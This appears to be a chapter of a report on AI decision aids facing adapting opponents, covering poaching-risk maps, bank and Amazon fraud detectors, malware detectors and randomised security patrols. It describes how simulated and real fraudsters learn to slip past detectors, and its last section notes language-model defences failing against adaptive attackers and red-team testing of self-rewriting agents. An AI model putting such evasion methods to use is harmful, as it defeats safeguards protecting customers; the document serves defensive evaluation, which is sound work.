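Nobody assigned these patrols at random, so other explanations are possible. Rangers can't find a snare in April that they removed in March, even if poachers haven't changed their plans. Rangers may also return to places where they have just found unusually many snares, and finds there would tend to fall anyway. Neither explanation readily accounts for the increase in neighbouring cells, so that increase is stronger evidence that poachers reacted to the patrols. The increase also differs from the result of the trial in Rajasthan, where drink-drivers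 who met police on one road avoided the next road too.

The PAWS tests provide little evidence about adaptation. A tenfold difference over eight months suggests that poachers didn't abandon the high-risk areas immediately, but an average can't show whether the difference was shrinking. To find out, researchers would need to compare finds per kilometre in the same places from month to month.

### Records of where rangers walked

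The central weakness of all this work is that rangers record poaching only where they patrol. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) notes that there are few other sources to fill the gap, because the animals can't report the crime. The record therefore depends on the earlier patrol policy as well as on the poachers. (Banks have a similar problem with payments they block, which the section on fraud and malware detectors covers.)

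In a hypothetical example, cells A and B each contain 20 snares and cell C contains none. Rangers find 5% of a cell's snares for each kilometre they walk in it. They walk 10 kilometres in A, 1 in B and none in C.

| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snares at first | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Snares found | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Snares after poachers react | 4 | 20 | 16 | 40 |
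| Snares found | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

At first, a program that counts finds would rate A ten times as dangerous as B. Dividing finds by the distance walked corrects this, but C has no finds to divide. When poachers notice the patrols and move 16 snares from A to C, finds drop by almost three-quarters although the number of snares hasn't changed, which looks like successful deterrence in the record. The Ugandan analysis could detect poachers moving to neighbouring cells only where rangers also patrolled those cells.

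PAWS partly accounts for uneven patrol effort. A cell where rangers found nothing after a long search is more likely to be free of snares than one they barely entered. PAWS therefore trains several models and combines their predictions. Each model keeps every find but ignores empty results from patrols below a certain level of effort. This method clearly improved predictions of later records. Given one cell with a find and one without, the most consistent version gave the higher risk to the cell with the find about 70% of the time in Murchison Falls, 72% in Queen Elizabeth and 78% in Srepok, compared with 50% for guessing. But those later records also came from places that rangers had chosen to patrol, so the test can't show how accurate the predictions are elsewhere in the parks.

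The planner can make the gap worse. It scores a cell as

g − βgν,

where g is the predicted chance of finding poaching, ν is the uncertainty of that prediction and β sets how cautious the planner is. With β = 1, a familiar cell with g = 0.3 and ν = 0.1 scores 0.27, while an unfamiliar one with g = 0.4 and ν = 0.6 scores only 0.16. A cautious planner sends rangers back to the familiar cell, and the unfamiliar one stays unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues report that this caution increases snare detection by 30% on average, but they calculated the gain with the planner's own scoring formula, not from snares in the field. They also suggest using the uncertainty the other way round, to choose places where rangers should collect more data.

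A newer project plans to test its predictions in places that rangers have rarely visited. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (August 2025) describes pilots planned for Murchison Falls and for Nigeria's Cross River National Park. Rangers will spend similar effort in areas of high, medium and low predicted risk without knowing which is which, so their expectations can't influence how hard they search. The main measure will be snares found per kilometre. The design includes no comparison with patrols that rangers choose themselves, so it will test the predictions much better than it will test whether following them reduces poaching.

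## Fraud and malware detectors in use

Unlike rangers, banks can learn from victims, because customers usually complain when money disappears from their accounts. But complaints arrive late, and customers don't complain about fraud that never went through. The delay and the missing complaints limit what a fraud detector can learn and how soon a bank can tell that criminals have changed their methods.

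### How a bank learns which payments were fraudulent

A card payment reaches the detector with details such as the amount, the time and the merchant's country. The detector adds summaries of recent activity on the card and the merchant's payment terminal, since a £400 pair of shoes is more suspicious on a card that has only ever bought petrol. Fixed rules and a learned model then assess the payment. The bank lets most payments through, blocks some, and has investigators look at a few of the most suspicious.

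To train the model, the bank needs labels showing which past payments were fraudulent. Investigators supply a small number quickly. For the rest, the bank waits days or weeks to see whether a customer reports a fraud. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a model. Banks also test new software carefully before using it, so more than six months can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

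If a bank trains a model on recent payments without waiting for customers to report fraud, many frauds will be labeled as honest. For example, if customers report a quarter of frauds within a week, three-quarters of last week's frauds will be mislabeled in the training data. Waiting four months makes the labels more accurate but leaves out the latest four months of payments. Either way, the training data has few correctly labeled examples of a new kind of fraud when it first appears.

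Another problem is that the bank may never learn whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent. Suppose a website generates 100 payments a day, 60 of them fraudulent. The bank blocks 95 of the 100 and lets through the five that look most ordinary, one of which is fraudulent.

| How the bank trains its next model | Recorded frauds | Apparent fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out blocked payments | 1 of 5 | 20% |
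| Counts every blocked payment as fraud | 96 of 100 | 96% |
| Knows the truth | 60 of 100 | 60% |

If the bank leaves blocked payments out of its training data, the website looks fairly safe and the next model may let the fraud back in. If the bank counts them all as fraud, it cannot discover which ones it blocked by mistake. Even if every fraudster abandoned the website, the bank could keep blocking 36 of the 40 honest payments a day and recording them as fraud. The record would then reflect the old policy, much as a poaching record reflects where rangers walked.

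### Amazon's FraudFox

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to accept and which to send to investigators. An investigation can reveal whether an order is fraudulent, so Amazon can get labels for both the orders it accepts and those it investigates.

Several separate programs first score the order's risk. FraudFox multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of fraud, y. Once Amazon learns the order's true status z, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest order, FraudFox changes each weight roughly in proportion to

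(uncertainty about the weights) × (that program's score) × (z − y).

Other things being equal, a fraud that the system had rated at 10% changes the weights nine times as much as one it had rated at 90%. The uncertainty normally shrinks with every new label, so a system with years of data would barely react to a new kind of fraud. To prevent this, FraudFox can multiply each update by a factor a, which makes the uncertainty change in proportion to a(a − 2). The uncertainty shrinks as usual when a = 1, stays the same when a = 2, and grows when a = 3, so that the latest orders count for more.

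This amounts to very frequent retraining, and it responds to any change, whoever caused it. Another part of FraudFox is meant specifically for adaptive opponents. Butler and colleagues say that fraudsters probe the system for holes, and that their orders then tend to gather just below the line between accepting and investigating. FraudFox therefore gives a labelled order at distance D from the line an importance of

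βe<sup>−αD</sup>.

With β = 1 and α = 2, an order on the line counts in full, one at a distance of 0.5 counts 37% as much, and one at a distance of 1 counts 14% as much. Amazon tries many values of α and β and keeps those that give the best combinations of the number of investigations and the value of the fraud caught per investigation. The formula isn't derived from a model of what fraudsters want.

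The line itself comes from costs. Let v be the value of the order, m the profit margin, d the share of the value that Amazon loses to a fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. If the probability of fraud is s, accepting the order earns vm(1 − s) − vds on average, and investigating it earns −c − f(1 − s). Accepting is better when

s < (vm + c + f) / (v(m + d) + f).

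Suppose the margin is 10%, a fraud costs 90% of the order's value, an investigation costs $5 and annoying an honest customer costs $10.

| Value of the order | Accept if the probability of fraud is below |
|---|---|
| $5 | Any value |
| $20 | 57% |
| $100 | 23% |
| $500 | 13% |

The calculation takes the probability of fraud as given. But once fraudsters discover that a $20 order can look quite suspicious and still go through, they have reason to place more such orders, and the old probabilities become too low. The line is therefore a best response to past data, unlike the kind of Stackelberg commitment that Brückner and Scheffer computed, which accounts for the opponent's reaction in advance. FraudFox corrects its weights after fraudsters react, when the labels arrive.

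The evidence that FraudFox works is thin. A chart in the paper shows visibly lower fraud losses with the system than without it, but Butler and colleagues smoothed the lines, give no figures for the losses, and don't explain how they estimated what would have happened without the system. In a separate test on artificial data, a nearly perfect risk program and a nearly useless one suddenly swapped accuracy. FraudFox recovered, and more quickly when it gave old data less weight. The swap happened only once and didn't depend on anything FraudFox did, so the test shows that the system can follow drift but not that it can cope with an opponent.

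The paper also reports no test comparing FraudFox with a version that lacks the extra weight near the line. It illustrates the crowding that justifies this weight but gives no count of real orders.

### A simulated fraudster

Researchers can see adaptation much more clearly if they simulate the fraudster. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) had a learning program submit a series of payments to a fraud detector. The program could choose some details of each payment, could read but not change others, and had no access to the rest, such as the card's history. Its only feedback after each attempt was whether the payment had gone through.

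The detector combined a fixed rule against extreme values with either a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) or a neural network. The table shows the simulated fraudster's average success rate over its first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts in two of the settings.

| Payments | Detector | 300 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, with card and terminal histories hidden | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% |
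| Artificial, with card and terminal histories hidden | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Real (2013), with a quarter of the details fixed and half hidden | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Real (2013), with a quarter of the details fixed and half hidden | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% |

On the artificial payments, the random forest had missed 18% of ordinary fraud and the neural network 19%. A bank comparing them on past data would have seen almost no difference, although the neural network was far easier to fool. The random forest's advantage also depended on what the fraudster could control. When the fraudster could choose every detail of the artificial payments, the fraudster's success rate against the random forest rose from 15% over the first 300 attempts to 75% over 4,000.

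A real fraudster would find this harder, because the detectors never changed during the attack and the simulated fraudster never ran out of cards. At a success rate of 28%, 4,000 attempts would include 2,880 failures, and a real bank might block the card after each one. The simulation also counted every accepted payment as a success, however small. The results show how quickly a persistent opponent could learn to fool a detector that doesn't change, but not how many criminals try.

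### Watching a detector before the reports arrive

A bank can monitor payments during the months before fraud reports come in. If the payments' amounts, times or places change, the detector may have become less accurate. Solozobov, who calls these months the blind period, tested this monitoring on about 590,000 online payments by adding artificial drift and hiding the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days.

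A combination of warning signs caught every case in which the distribution of payment features changed, but none in which only the features' relationship to fraud changed. No method that uses features alone could have detected the second kind of change, because the features' distribution was the same before and after.

Fraud is so rare that it can shift from one kind of payment to another with little visible change in the features of payments overall. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 foreign payments and 90,000 domestic ones a day, and all 100 of the day's frauds are among the foreign ones. If every fraudster switches to domestic payments, foreign payments fall by 1% and domestic ones rise by about 0.1%. Both changes would be indistinguishable from normal daily variation, but a detector that concentrates on foreign payments would miss all the fraud.

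Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, propose checking whether an account resembles the accounts it deals with, because criminals find this resemblance harder to imitate. Honest accounts tend to have it, while a newly created fraudulent account has no history of dealing with similar accounts. Their detector learns the usual resemblance from accounts that nobody has reported for some time, and needs no examples of fraud. They tested it on about 153,000 Ethereum cryptocurrency accounts and 11,000 Reddit users.

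In tests against four simulated attacks, the detector rated a randomly chosen attacker as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest account at least 96% of the time. As honest behaviour drifted, the detector kept flagging close to its target of 5% of honest accounts. A standard model of the same general type, which ignored neighbouring accounts, ended up flagging 89–100% of honest accounts.

The detector relies on attackers being unable to control the accounts around them. One simulated attacker tried to get round this by connecting to the ten best-connected honest accounts, and another by creating 50 decoys. But a criminal who takes over an established account inherits its real history. British banks recorded 82,030 takeovers of card accounts in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, their trade association. Its figures can also be used to look for reactions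 by real criminals.

### Did better card security move fraud elsewhere?

Criminals can observe chip cards and stronger identity checks just as they can observe a detector, although these protections are not learned policies. If criminals respond by switching methods, fraud should fall where the new protection applies and rise where it doesn't.

Chips made it much harder to use a counterfeit card copied from a magnetic stripe. UK Finance credits chips with a fall in counterfeit fraud that began in 2008. Criminals still make such cards but typically use them in countries that haven't fully adopted chips, which is consistent with displacement.

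The next protection was strong customer authentication, which requires two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. British card issuers had to apply it to online purchases from March 2022. In the table, remote purchases are those a criminal makes with stolen card details online, by phone or by post. Authorised payments are transfers that customers make themselves after a criminal deceives them.

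| Fraud in the UK | 2016 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £4.7m | £4.7m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchases | £432.3m | £412.5m | £360.5m | £423.5m |
| Remote-purchase cases | 1.44m | 2.43m | 2.13m | 3.20m |
| Average loss per remote-purchase case | £300 | £170 | £169 | £132 |
| Authorised payments | No comparable data | £583.2m | £459.7m | £576.4m |

Between 2016 and 2025, counterfeit losses fell by £32m and remote-purchase losses also fell, by £9m. These declines don't rule out an earlier move from counterfeit cards to online fraud, because Britain had already used chip cards for years by 2016. Losses from lost or stolen cards and from card identity theft together rose by £27.5m, which might reflect displacement or the growing number of cards. Relative to spending, card fraud fell by about a third over the same period.

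After strong authentication was introduced, remote-purchase losses fell for two years and then rose above their 2021 level. UK Finance reports that criminals now trick customers into revealing authentication codes, then use them to buy things or to add the card to a digital wallet. The fall and recovery are consistent with criminals needing time to find a way around the new check. But fraud losses were unusually high in 2021, during the pandemic, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

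UK Finance also credits authentication with reducing the average loss per case, but most of that reduction came before the new rule. The average had already dropped from £300 to £170 by 2021, more than three-quarters of the total fall, and it barely changed in the rule's first two years. Authentication may still have contributed, because some banks used passcodes before they had to. Criminals may also have preferred small purchases because detectors examine them less closely, as FraudFox does with its cost-based line.

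Losses from authorised payments fell by £123.5m in 2022 and 2023, although the number of cases rose by 19%. The fall suggests that authentication did not simply push criminals from cards to authorised payments. Fraud on British cards did not move abroad either. Overseas transactions accounted for 27% of card losses in 2021 and 25% in 2025.

Unauthorised and authorised fraud diverged more clearly in the first half of 2026. Cases of unauthorised fraud, in which the customer approves nothing, fell by 17% from a year earlier, while authorised cases rose by 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Unauthorised losses fell by only about £7m, but authorised losses rose by about £57m. Criminals who switched from unauthorised to authorised fraud could account for most of that rise only if they made far more money from their new victims than from their old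 ones.

### Evidence from the rest of Europe

Authentication has had similarly mixed effects in the European Economic Area. The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, finds that authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop, especially on cards, but that fraud that relies on deceiving customers is growing. Total fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. The report calls the fraud rate stable at around 0.002% of the value of payments, but rounding would hide a rise of a fifth, from 0.0020% to 0.0024%.

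Card fraud was about 17 times as common when the recipient was outside the EEA, where strong authentication may not be compulsory. The authentication rule probably explains some of this gap. But payments to distant merchants may always have been riskier, and one year's data can't show whether fraud moved there. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* provides better evidence that fraudsters reacted to the rule. It reports that the two institutions found fraudsters targeting payments exempt from authentication.

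Authenticated bank transfers can have a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones, probably because banks authenticate large or risky transfers more consistently, as Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025) reports. A program trained on these records could mistakenly treat authentication as a cause of fraud.

Fraud also differs between cards and transfers. In most card fraud the criminal places the order, while in transfer fraud the most common method in nearly every country is to deceive the customer, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Authentication confirms who is paying, so it doesn't stop a deceived customer from making the transfer.

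### A rule that covers some transfers and not others

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule covers domestic transfers through the Faster Payments and CHAPS payment systems. It doesn't cover international transfers, transfers within the same bank, or Bacs, an older system that employers use for wages. Banks therefore have more reason to stop fraud on the covered systems, and criminals may have more success through other kinds of transfer.

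Which?, a British consumer organisation, has pointed out a sharp rise in fraud through international and same-bank transfers. UK Finance gives figures for each payment system, so fraud through these transfers can be compared with fraud through the covered systems.

| Authorised fraud | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments through covered systems | 409,982 | 415,194 | 486,233 |
| Payments through other systems | 7,478 | 12,985 | 33,200 |
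| Losses through covered systems | £403.3m | £400.1m | £478.5m |
| Losses through other systems | £56.4m | £83.8m | £97.9m |
| Other systems' share of losses | 12% | 17% | 17% |

The number of fraudulent payments through other systems rose by 156% in 2025, compared with 17% for the covered ones. Losses through other systems rose by 17%, slightly less than the 20% rise through covered systems, so the evidence of displacement is weaker than it looks from the number of payments. Most of the new payments were small transfers within the same bank, where the average fraudulent payment dropped from about £1,400 to about £500.

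The other systems' share of losses increased in 2024, but the rule was in force for only the last three months of that year. Criminals might have moved to them in anticipation, or something else might have caused the increase. UK Finance also records a fraud when the bank confirms it, which for an investment scam can be years after the payment. The covered systems include some payments that the rule leaves out, such as those by large companies.

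Another change in authorised fraud looks more like a response to the protections. Some scams redirect a payment that the customer meant for somebody else, for example with a fake invoice that gives new bank details. Banks can often catch these by checking that the name on the account matches the intended recipient. In other scams, the criminal is the intended recipient, selling a car or an investment that doesn't exist, so the name matches. Losses from redirected payments fell from £220m in 2020 to £139m in 2025, while losses from the other kind rose from £200m to £437m.

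Criminals may have abandoned the scams that banks had learned to catch. But social media advertising could have made fake investments and sales more profitable at the same time, and UK Finance blames such advertising for much of the growth. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations, because either would produce the same rise.

### Why tests flatter malware detectors

Like a fraud detector, a malware detector learns from past examples and then classifies new ones. Its examples are programs that experts have labelled as safe or malicious, described by features such as the permissions an app requests. Researchers often evaluate such detectors by collecting programs from several years, training on a random 80% and testing on the other 20%.

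Splitting the data at random into training and test sets makes the detector look better than it would be in use. Suppose a new family of malware appears in June, with 100 nearly identical versions. A random 80/20 split puts about 80 of them in the training data and 20 in the test data, so the detector is tested on malware almost identical to what it trained on. A detector released in May would have trained on none of the 100.

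Published detectors for Android malware have reached F1 scores of up to 0.99. (The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) trained three detectors on apps from one year and tested them on apps from the following two. The detectors performed much worse than when training and test apps were split at random, and their performance declined over time.

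They also criticised tests with an unrealistic proportion of malware. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of safe apps.

| Share of malware among the apps | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |

Every row uses the same detector. Usually, far fewer than 1% of payments are fraudulent, so a test in which half are fraudulent is a poor guide to how many honest customers a bank will wrongly flag.

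Training a detector on older apps and testing it on newer ones gives a better estimate of how fast it decays, but doesn't measure how malware writers respond to it. They wrote the test apps before researchers trained the detector, so any decay must have another cause. Malware writers may have been avoiding commercial antivirus products that look for the same features, or new versions of Android may have changed how all apps work. Brückner and Scheffer's spam tests had the same limitation. A detector in use could decay faster, because its opponents can test their work against it.

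### Real attackers prefer simple methods

Much of the research on fooling detectors assumes an attacker who calculates gradients to find the changes to a program or image that would most lower its suspicion score. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that most real attackers use simpler methods. In one of their cases, attackers got fraudulent web pages past a commercial phishing detector with tricks such as altering a company's logo.

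The payment figures fit this argument. Criminals bypassed strong authentication by asking customers for the code. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, writes in a foreword to UK Finance's report that attempted scams at nine British financial institutions rose 62% in 2025, while malware and remote access declined as methods of fraud. Lunghi and colleagues likewise cite research in which most criminals with a newly stolen card seemed to ignore its owner's usual spending, although imitating it might have helped them avoid detection.

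Attackers who use simple methods can still adapt. A fraudster who tries a smaller purchase after a large one fails is reacting to the detector. But if real attackers use simple methods, sophisticated simulated attacks are a less reliable way to estimate how much a detector will lose in practice. A bank that prepares only for an opponent like the one in *FRAUD-RLA* may neglect simpler frauds, such as a caller pretending to be from the bank.

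The evidence probably somewhat understates how common sophisticated attacks are, because the most successful ones are the least likely to be discovered. They could also become more common if automation makes them cheap. BioCatch says that criminals already use AI to personalise scams and to get past identity checks with fake video.

### Telling adaptation from drift

A detector's success rate can fall whether or not opponents have adapted, but the kind of error can give a first indication of the cause. If a detector flags more and more honest accounts, as the standard model did in Bayram and Cordy's tests, honest behaviour has probably changed, since honest people have little reason to evade detection. A rise in missed fraud is harder to interpret, because criminals change their methods for many reasons.

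If a rule changes on a known date, timing can help distinguish a reaction by criminals from ordinary drift, which should not track that date. A reaction should begin after criminals have had a chance to notice the change, and should be strongest where the new rule has the most effect. In Britain, the fall and recovery of remote-purchase fraud roughly fits the timing of strong authentication, but the share of losses from systems not covered by reimbursement rose too early to be a simple reaction to it.

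Crowding just below a detector's threshold is a more specific sign that fraudsters are adapting, but it can also appear when they aren't. Suppose fraudsters who are unaware of the detector place 10 orders with suspicion scores between 0 and 0.2, 20 between 0.2 and 0.4, 40 between 0.4 and 0.6, and 80 above 0.6. If the detector blocks everything above 0.6, 40 of the 70 fraudulent orders that get through will be just below the threshold, where they would have been without it. A detector with reasonably good scores will usually produce this pattern even if fraudsters don't react to it.

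To detect adaptation, a bank has to change the score above which it blocks orders. Suppose it lowers this threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. If criminals don't react, the bank will stop the 40 frauds that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and still miss the 30 that score below 0.4. If they adapt, more frauds will score below 0.4. The bank also has to keep scoring orders with the old model during the comparison, because a new model could give the same orders different scores.

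Comparing places under different rules provides a further check, as comparing different measures of money did for Goodhart. If criminals react to a new rule, fraud should change mainly in the place that adopted it and in places to which they can easily move. Seers reports for Reuters that Britain is the only country that requires banks to reimburse victims of authorised fraud, so comparing it with similar countries before and after October 2024 could be informative, though the results would be hard to interpret because many scammers operate internationally.

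| Evidence | Timing after a rule change | Crowding at the line | Places or systems under different rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | None | Asserted, not measured | None |
| UK Finance | Fits authentication roughly, reimbursement poorly | None | More payments outside the reimbursement rule, but no larger share of losses than in 2024 |
| EBA and ECB | Deception grew after authentication | None | Much more card fraud outside the area, without a comparison over time |
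| Solozobov | Artificial drift only | None | None |
| Bayram and Cordy | None | None | None |
| *TESSERACT* | None | None | None |

None of these sources describes a test that assigned rules at random, as the researchers in Chile, Rajasthan and Kenya did. A bank could run a similar test by lowering its threshold for a randomly chosen half of its customers. If fraud rose just below the new threshold for those customers but not for the others, it would be hard to explain as drift. Criminals who noticed the difference might switch to the other half, so the bank would also need to check whether fraud against that half had risen above its level before the test.

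## What an AI decision aid needs against an adapting opponent

A decision aid only makes recommendations, so opponents face what the staff do with that advice. Its designers have to plan for staff who may follow the advice, change it or ignore it, and for opponents who study the resulting policy. The theory, contests and trials described so far suggest five requirements.

### State what opponents can observe, and how soon

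Designers should write down whether opponents can see the rule, the probabilities behind it, each day's choice, or only the results of their own attempts. In the two-road game, the defender's loss ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 a night depending on the patrol's policy and what the smuggler could see.

Designers can sometimes estimate how long opponents will need to adapt. Over 100 nights, "always A" beat the mixed strategy only if the smuggler took more than about 31 nights to catch on. If the patrol covered road A with probability 0.75, it would be there 11 nights in a row only 4% of the time. A smuggler who watches the road every night and sees the patrol there 11 nights in a row can be fairly sure that it is always there, so "always A" is a poor choice against him. A smuggler who can't watch, and sends one cargo a week down road A, would need 11 weeks and lose 11 cargoes to learn as much.

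If designers don't know what opponents see, they can assume that opponents see everything. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, assume this about an attacker inside a computer network because insiders may have this information, defenders generally don't know what an attacker has found out, and the assumption makes the game much easier to solve. The assumption also makes the defender cautious, which is a disadvantage whenever opponents don't react.

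Designers can also be wrong about what opponents want. Hammar and colleagues cite NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Many organisations responded as if it were ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but its purpose was destruction. Their program gives each of several possible models a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes the network. They prove that the probabilities settle on the models that fit best, even if none is correct. On a replica of a network with 64 servers, the program blocked a larger share of attacks than Snort, an established intrusion-prevention system, and a smaller share of legitimate traffic. If all the models are wrong, the best of them can still be a bad guide, because an optimal strategy is only as good as the game it was computed for, as Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2017) point out in *Learning to Play Stackelberg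 Security Games*.

### Recommend probabilities where predictability is costly

Until 2007, the police at Los Angeles airport ran one vehicle checkpoint a day, in a fixed order that repeated. Anyone who wrote down one full cycle could predict the next. ARMOR, the system that replaced this routine, chooses checkpoints at random but favours the most important roads. Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, describe how it works:

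1. Officers enter the hours to cover and the number of checkpoints available.
2. The program lists every possible combination of checkpoints. For several types of attacker, it scores each combination against an attack on each road. The scores depend on the damage an attack would do, the attacker's abilities and the volume of traffic, because heavy traffic makes an attacker harder to catch.
3. It computes the best probabilities for the combinations, assuming that each type of attacker knows these probabilities and picks its own best road.
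4. It draws one combination at random for each time slot.

In step 3, the program chooses the probabilities x to maximise

Σ<sub>l</sub> p<sub>l</sub> R<sub>l</sub>(x, j<sub>l</sub>(x)),

where p<sub>l</sub> is the probability of facing attacker type l, j<sub>l</sub>(x) is that type's best response to x, and R<sub>l</sub> is the resulting payoff to the police. With three roads and two checkpoints, for example, it might choose A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Roads A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and the less important road C 30%.

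ARMOR also schedules the airport's dog patrols. On one Friday, its schedule for three dog teams scored 1.37 in the model, while six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability scored −1.47. The comparison uses the payoffs and attacker behaviour that ARMOR assumes, so no other schedule with the same number of teams could have scored higher. It shows how much the weighting helps if the model is right.

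*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) summarises tests that depend less on the model. In a laboratory game, people planned attacks on gold guarded by pirates. The pirates did better with ARMOR's strategy than with equal probabilities, whether the attackers could observe the defence perfectly, partly or not at all. At the airport, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints in January 2009 turned up firearms. But the paper gives no figure for the old routine, and the airport had meanwhile increased its budget, added checkpoints and started moving them during the day.

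Taylor and colleagues argue that switching such a system on and off to measure its effect would be impractical at best and unethical at worst. This objection is strong for an airport that terrorists may attack, but weaker for everyday enforcement, as the randomised trial of police checkpoints in Rajasthan shows.

### Patrol boats in Boston

The US Coast Guard has used a related system, PROTECT, in the port of Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, explain that each patrol visits a set of areas and does something at each, from passing by to a longer inspection. If an activity stops an attack with probability A, the defender's payoff for that target is

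A × (reward for stopping the attack) + (1 − A) × (penalty if it succeeds).

With A = 0.5, a reward of 150 and a penalty of −50, the payoff is 50. Risk analysts supplied the rewards and penalties.

ARMOR's patrols are designed for attackers who always choose their best target, whereas PROTECT uses quantal response, a model in which λ measures how strongly attackers favour better targets. Coast Guard experts suggested a broad range for λ. The researchers used 0.5 to 4 and chose the patrol designed for λ = 1.5 because it had the best average result across that range. In simulations where crews did not follow the schedule exactly, it also performed better than a patrol designed for a perfectly rational attacker. That patrol leaves several targets equally attractive, so a missed visit to any of them creates a new weakest point, while the quantal-response patrol usually has only one weakest target.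 This matters because port crews may have to leave a patrol for other duties.

Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and important areas sometimes received fewer visits than minor ones. Both patterns largely disappeared afterwards. A team of mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved, and crews began reporting illicit activity where none had been documented before. However, the mock attackers had also helped to improve the crews' instructions, so it is unclear how much the schedule contributed to the new reports. Boston was also a fairly easy test, because the Coast Guard chose it partly for its simple geography, according to Defense Media Network.

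The evidence is good that both systems made patrols less regular. Whether they prevented any attacks is unknown.

### How staff took to random advice

Airport officers liked no longer having to write schedules, but they disliked an early version that dictated the dog patrols in detail. Boat crews in Boston had the same objection to a plan that sent them from target to target. In both places, the researchers replaced the detailed instructions with ones that left staff some discretion.

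Some Coast Guard users doubted that the schedules were random. One pointed out that the same area kept coming up, but it did so because it was far more important than the others. Another complaint was that no patrol in a 60-day test had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. If the program draws 60 start times from 24 equally likely hours, the chance that a particular hour never comes up is (23/24)<sup>60</sup>, or about 8%, so on average about two hours will be missing, as they were in the test. The researchers ended up writing a layman's briefing on probability.

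Such doubts matter because staff may correct a schedule they think looks wrong, and people are bad at producing random sequences. Pita and colleagues cite Wagenaar's 1972 review of experiments showing this, and the old schedules in Los Angeles and Boston fit that finding.

Suppose a supervisor refuses to send the two-road patrol to road B two nights in a row, because that doesn't look random. To still cover road A on 75% of nights overall, the patrol must go to B on a third of the nights that follow a night on A.

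| Last night's patrol | Chance of A tonight | Smuggler's best road | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road A | 67% | A | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| Road B | 100% | B | 1 |

The defender loses 1 a night against a smuggler who knows where the patrol was last night. That is the same loss as if the patrol always covered A, so the supervisor's small correction removes all the benefit of randomising.

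Overriding can also make an organisation less predictable. Suppose the aid always recommends road A. A supervisor who secretly draws lots and sends the patrol to road B one night in four cuts the worst-case loss from 1 to 0.75. An officer with a reliable tip about tonight's cargo should also use it. Overrides do harm when they follow a habit that opponents can learn.

ARMOR lets officers require or forbid a checkpoint, and warns them when they require a combination it would almost never choose or forbid one it would often choose. In the example with three roads, if officers forbid a checkpoint on C, A and B always have one. Taylor and colleagues report that officers left the recommended schedules unchanged, and take this as a sign of confidence. But it also means that the deployment produced no evidence about the effects of overrides. An organisation can get that evidence by recording each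 override and the reason for it, then checking whether the schedule staff carried out is easier to predict than the one the aid recommended.

### Test against newly trained opponents

An aid may do well against every attack its designers know and still lose to a new one, as the Go program did after nine rounds of defence. Language-model defences that passed fixed tests have also failed against attackers who adapted to them. An acceptance test therefore needs opponents who train or practise against the finished system, including its fallback and its usual overrides.

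The result means little without knowing how much time and computing the testers had, how many attempts they made, whether they had a copy of the system, and whether they started from a known attack. Even if an attack fails 300 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 1%, since an attack with that rate has a 5% chance of failing all 300 times. A better attack might succeed far more often.

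The report should give the average result on past data alongside the worst result testers found. For the two-road patrol, the average alone would favour "always A" and hide its higher worst-case loss. Testing also takes substantial resources, as the Go experiments showed. Once designers have trained the aid on an attack, that attack becomes a fixed test, so they need new opponents for the next version.

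Updates need a separate test, since a new version may look better only because opponents happened to be weak that week. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, developed such a test for language-model agents that rewrite their own instructions. The test runs the old and new instructions against the same stored versions of past opponents, with the same random events. The agent adopts the new instructions only if they earn more by a set margin.

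Using the same random events saves a lot of testing. The variance of the difference between two results X and Y is

Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y).

If two game results each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their difference has a variance of 0.2, compared with 2 if the games are unrelated. The correlated games then need only a tenth as many comparisons to give the same precision.

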